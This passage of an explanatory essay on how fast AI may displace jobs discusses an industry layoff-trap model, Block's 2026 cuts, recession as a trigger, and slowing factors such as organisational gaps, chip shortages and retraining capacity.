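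The same researchers compare the adoption of AI to the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. The researchers think the change could spread faster this time, because an office can reorganise its work around AI agents without needing a new building.

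Meanwhile, the amount of unused AI capability is growing. In January, the tenth of OpenAI's business customers that use AI most intensively generated 2.6 times as much AI output per active user as those in the middle, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. By June, they generated 8.3 times as much. OpenAI ranks the firms again each month, so the leaders may not be the same companies, and it acknowledges that the amount of text a model produces is an imperfect measure of value. Still, most firms now have much further to go to catch up.

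#### Reasons for firms to move together

Competition could push firms in the same direction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but the resulting loss of spending falls on all the firms in the industry. In the model's basic version,

share a firm automates = (saving − lost spending ÷ number of firms) ÷ friction

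share that is best for all firms = (saving − lost spending) ÷ friction

where friction measures how quickly the remaining jobs get harder to automate. Suppose automating a job saves $60, costs the industry $40 in lost spending, and friction is 100. Ten competing firms each automate 56% of their jobs, although 20% would be best for them collectively. With these numbers, each firm ends up about $4.50 per job worse off than if nobody had automated anything.

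The model is a good explanation of why firms might automate too much, but a poor one of why they would do it suddenly. In the model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so one firm's layoffs don't set off the next firm's. As AI gets cheaper, each extra dollar saved adds only one percentage point to the automated share. Firms replace everyone at once only if friction disappears, and Friar's list of obstacles suggests that plenty remains.

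The payments company Block abruptly cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In 2025, American employers cited AI in about 55,000 of more than a million announced job cuts, or roughly 5%. Todd's review of AI forecasts found no large effect on employment by October 2026.

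VentureBeat's *Gradually then suddenly* argues that downturns have often sped up the adoption of new technology, and that the next one may make gradual automation sudden. A recession seems to be the most plausible cause of a shock, because managers who have put off a painful reorganisation would all face pressure to cut costs in the same few months.

#### Reasons to expect a slower change

Companies seem to find it hard to spread the gains from AI beyond a few teams. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the rest of the company hasn't followed. They also say the small teams have caused political fights over who does what. Mollick thinks this is largely because each AI system works with one person at a time, while a company depends on people working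 together. These are anecdotes from firms that adopted AI aggressively, so the typical firm is probably further behind.

The shortage of chips would also slow a rush. If most companies suddenly wanted to use agents as heavily as the leading ones do, AI providers couldn't serve them all. Falling costs would ease this over time. OpenAI estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has dropped about fortyfold a year, but prices can't fall that far in the few weeks a rush would take.

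In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues simulated what happens to workers if AI becomes much easier to adopt. They cut the cost of adoption by 90% and made nine times as much work open to automation, among other changes. Even with the changes combined, long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5%, partly because workers retrained. The long-run result is reassuring, but people could still have several very bad years before then.

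How bad those years are depends on how fast people can retrain. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, assumes that only a limited number of displaced workers can retrain at once, and finds that faster adoption concentrates job losses in a shorter period. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million people lose their jobs and training programmes have room for 100,000 a year. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, nobody has to wait, but if they all come within two years, 800,000 people are still waiting at the end of the second.

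That is a reason to begin using today's models early and steadily, which is roughly what OpenAI recommends. But stronger models open more jobs to automation, so building them sooner could mean that more workers need retraining before the first group has finished.
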